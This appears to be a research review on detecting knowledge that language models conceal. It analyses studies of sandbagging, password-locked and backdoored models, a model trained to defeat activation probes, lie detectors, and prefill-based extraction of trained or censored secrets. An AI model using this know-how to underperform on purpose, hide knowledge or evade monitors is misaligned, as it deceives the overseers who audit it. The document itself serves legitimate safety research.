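Suppose four options score 0.2, 1.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the model chooses the third. D is 1.5, which suggests the model recognised the second option and avoided it. If the scores are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the same choice gives a D of only 0.1, as we would expect from a guess. For this last step, Dingeto takes the direction from the model before it was trained to conceal.

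Dingeto counts a question as *known* only if the original model answers it correctly with the options in every rotated order (ABCD, BCDA and so on). With four options, a random guesser would pass about once in 256 questions, and a model that always chose the same letter would never pass.

This rule keeps partial knowledge out of the known group, but it is unclear whether the unknown group includes it. Under the stated definition, a question that the model gets right in three of four orders is unknown, which mixes partial knowledge into the unknown group and probably lowers the AUC. But when discussing limitations, Dingeto describes such questions as discarded, in which case the AUC is probably too high for a real audit, where borderline questions are common.

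The table gives the AUC for separating concealed answers from unknown questions, with the corresponding d' in brackets. The output observer uses the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, and the text observer uses only the wording.

| Model | Internal | Output | Text alone | Internal and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger is present | 0.718 (0.82) | 0.645 (0.53) | 0.517 (0.06) | not reported |
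| Password-locked | 0.892 (1.75) | 0.845 (1.44) | 0.660 (0.58) | 0.929 (2.08) |
| Circuit-broken | 0.848 (1.45) | 0.860 (1.53) | 0.621 (0.44) | 0.899 (1.80) |

A *password-locked* model shows its ability only when the prompt contains a password. *Circuit-breaking* is training that disrupts the internal activity leading to unwanted answers. Other researchers built these two models. Dingeto tested them with different questions and a version of the internal observer that reads several layers, so results can be safely compared only within a row.

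For the trained model, the internal observer leads by 0.073 in AUC (95% interval 0.048 to 0.097). The lead shrinks to 0.047 for the password-locked model, partly because AUC has less room to rise near 1. In d', the lead is about 0.3 for both the trained and password-locked models. It disappears for the circuit-broken model. Dingeto attributes this pattern to the password-locked and circuit-broken models giving their wrong answers with low confidence, which shows in the output probabilities. A user who saw only the chosen letter would have less information.

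The ignorant comparison is weaker because it uses different questions for the known and unknown sets. The text column shows that, for the password-locked model, wording alone separates the two sets with an AUC of 0.660. Putting the same questions to a model that knows the answers and one that doesn't would remove this difference.

Dingeto also compared lies with honest answers by having a Gemma model answer the same known questions both honestly and deceptively. The output observer's AUC fell from 0.99 for the least confident lies to 0.68 for the most confident, while the internal observer's stayed near 0.95. These AUCs are much higher than those for the trained model, but the task is easier, since an answer key alone would separate the lies from the honest answers with an AUC of 1.

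The remaining comparison is with unlearned models. Dingeto used a method called RMU to remove knowledge from Gemma, and the share of questions where the highest-scoring option was correct fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for unknown questions. But in a run that targeted only cybersecurity knowledge, the share also fell from 91% to 68% for biology and from 76% to 51% for chemistry. Dingeto calls the effect specific to the target subject, though drops of 23 and 25 points suggest wider damage. A low share can therefore mean that the knowledge is gone or that it has become harder to detect. Light retraining can bring some unlearned knowledge back, so an unlearned model may not be fully ignorant.

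### What the gap between two observers measures

Subtracting the output observer's d' from the internal observer's gives an estimate of how much the output conceals. But each d' is only a lower bound on what an ideal observer would achieve, so the difference can be larger or smaller than the true gap. Suppose the ideal values are 3 inside the model and 2 in its output, so the true gap is 1. A laboratory whose internal and output observers reach 2.8 and 1.0 will report a gap of 1.8, and one whose observers reach 1.5 and 1.9 will report −0.4.

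The true gap can't be negative, because the model computes its output probabilities from its activations, and processing never adds information. If an output observer reliably does better than the internal observer, the internal observer must be missing information that the activations contain. The circuit-broken model's difference of 0.012 is too small to establish this by itself, but adding the output evidence to the internal evidence raised the AUC from 0.848 to 0.899. The combined d' was 1.80, and it would have been about 2.1 if the two observers had used independent evidence, so their evidence partly overlaps.

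Failing to detect knowledge in a model's activations is also weak evidence of ignorance. Dingeto trained one model to defeat the readout, and recognition fell to 34%, against 31% for unknown questions. More elaborate readings of the activations found nothing either. But without its trigger, the model answered only 11% of the questions correctly, when guessing would have given 25%. As with GPT-5.4's stories, the low score revealed that the model had the knowledge.

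Auditors can't count on concealment to produce below-chance scores. *Below-Chance Blindness* tested three small models on ten-option questions in four subjects, with an instruction to underperform deliberately. None of the 12 scores fell below the 10% expected from guessing. Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction. Llama obeyed by choosing E or F 58% of the time, regardless of the right answer, and its accuracy rose by 33 points on physics questions whose answer was E. When told instead to choose the least likely answer, Qwen scored 2.4% in economics, so it was able to avoid right answers.

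In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define *hidden knowledge* as a gap between internal and output observers. They sampled up to 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions and measured how often an observer ranked a right answer above a wrong one, which is a forced-choice score. Across three models, a simple classifier reading the model's activations beat the best output observer by 40% on average, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

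Percentage increases are a poor measure of this gap because chance is 50%. Rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and from 0.60 to 0.84 are both 40% increases, but d' increases by 0.74 in the first case and 1.05 in the second.

The definition also requires the internal observer to beat *every* output observer, but the experiment tested only three. The best was always the probability the model assigned to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. Without this observer, Llama's small gap would have been much larger, and Llama would have seemed to hide much more. Adding a fourth output observer might shrink the other gaps in the same way.

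Nobody had told these models to hide anything. For 9% of questions, the internal classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. When asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma usually answered BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. Such failures count as concealment in the sense used here, which doesn't require intention, but auditors looking for sandbagging would have to distinguish them from deliberate ones.

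### Classifiers that look for concealed knowledge

Auditors often don't know which topic a model might be hiding. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) therefore looked for signs of concealment in writing on unrelated topics. They made models withhold a topic, such as athletes or wars, unless the user gave a password. Then they had these models and the unmodified originals write short stories, and trained a classifier to tell the two sets of stories apart.

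The classifier was right 98% of the time when the writer had been trained to withhold the topic. The trained writers had become less fluent and more repetitive, so the classifier may have detected damage from the training more than concealment. Accuracy was 63% when the writer was only told to withhold the topic in its prompt. Even a classifier trained on the same writer's stories reached at most 73% for models of around 8 billion parameters, and classifiers mostly failed on unfamiliar writers and topics. Ten students who had studied labelled examples scored 64% on the prompted writer and 70% on the trained one.

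For Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, accuracy was no better than chance because the classifiers gave every story the same label. On a test with equal numbers of each kind of story, that produces 50% accuracy however much evidence the stories contain. In signal detection terms, the criterion was beyond all the evidence, so the hit rate equaled the false-alarm rate. Chance accuracy is therefore not enough to support Ashok and colleagues' conclusion that larger models conceal their knowledge better. The classifiers' scores might still have ranked the two kinds of story differently, and an AUC would show whether they did.

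Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an example of this in *Did you lie?* when they tested lie detectors on models trained to deceive. One detector that reads activations had a median accuracy of 52% but a median AUC of 0.75. That AUC corresponds to a d' of 0.95, which would give 68% accuracy with an unbiased criterion. The detector's cut-off came from ordinary conversations and suited these models badly.

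Ashok and colleagues tried larger classifiers, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, but these also failed. This is some evidence that a weak observer wasn't the problem, though a larger classifier wouldn't help if training failed in the same way each time. Tests on Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters provide better evidence. As the models grew, classifiers became worse at detecting prompted concealment but still detected trained concealment at every size, so they could learn from the larger models' stories. However, this positive control doesn't cover the models on which the classifiers failed, which were larger than 32 billion parameters.

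Even if the decline is real, it may not reflect better hiding. The comparison is fair because both writers know about athletes and only one was told not to discuss them. But a story about a dragon gives that writer nothing to hide, so a model that follows the instruction exactly should write the same story with or without it, and no observer could tell which writer had the instruction. Smaller models may leak because they apply the instruction where it isn't relevant.

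Results on direct lies show the opposite trend. Cooney and colleagues told 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about facts they knew. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. These detectors used more information than the story classifiers, including activations, answer probabilities and written reasoning. More capable models may also follow an order to lie more consistently, which would make detection easier even if their lies were no less skilful.

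### Auditors who try to extract a secret

An auditor can also try to make the model reveal what it knows. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret but deny having it. One kind gives hints about a secret word, another follows an encoded instruction, and the third writes as though it knows the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as the auditor. These are its results when the prompts asked for the secret directly:

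| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary reply only | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| Words favoured by a middle layer | 4.1% | 21.4 | 66.2% |
| Words most similar to the activations | 2.8% | 52.2 | 57.9% |
| Descriptions of active internal features | 1.4% | 26.3 | 87.0% |
| Replies written with noise added to the activations | 1.4% | 16.8 | 57.1% |
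| Replies after many examples of revealed secrets | 1.5% | 18.0 | 56.1% |
| A reply that the auditor had begun | 4.3% | 95.9 | 95.5% |
| The model's continuation of the user's message | 7.2% | 96.8 | 97.7% |

The columns have different scales. A random guess would be right half the time for the gender and almost never for the word. The middle column is a score out of 100 for the closest of five guesses.

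The last two methods change what the model writes. In one, the auditor starts the reply with words such as "My secret is:" and lets the model finish. In the other, the model completes a message from the user that begins "Yes, it's:". Their high scores show that the model holds the secret and can be made to reveal it, but they don't measure leakage from ordinary replies. For gender, an auditor who saw only ordinary replies did no better than chance.

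Cywiński and colleagues checked the internal methods by also running them on the original models, which lacked the secret. With ordinary questions, an auditor given descriptions of internal features identified the gender 85.4% of the time for the trained models and 50.0% for the originals. The auditor was therefore detecting something that the training had added.

Researchers dispute how firmly the models hold their secrets. In Cywiński and colleagues' own test, the gender models chose between two answers about as well as a model that had been told the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues used less direct tasks, such as translating a sentence whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender, and the model trained to think the user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time. If a model holds a belief only in some situations, a failed extraction may reflect ignorance at that moment.

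Checking what a model believes creates a further difficulty, because anyone who shows that it believes the opposite of what it says has already detected the lie somewhere. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models and kept only cases where the written reasoning revealed the belief. A judge that read this reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 82%, which they attribute partly to this selection.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese models that already censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, so no secrets had to be trained into them. Having the model continue the user's message, the best method in the table above, made answers *less* honest than leaving the model alone. Training one Qwen model on examples of honesty about other subjects worked much better, raising the share of tested facts that it stated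 correctly over ten answers to each question from 26% to 73%. The training examples contained none of those facts, so the model must already have known the ones it stated. It may not know the other 27%, or it may still be withholding some of them.
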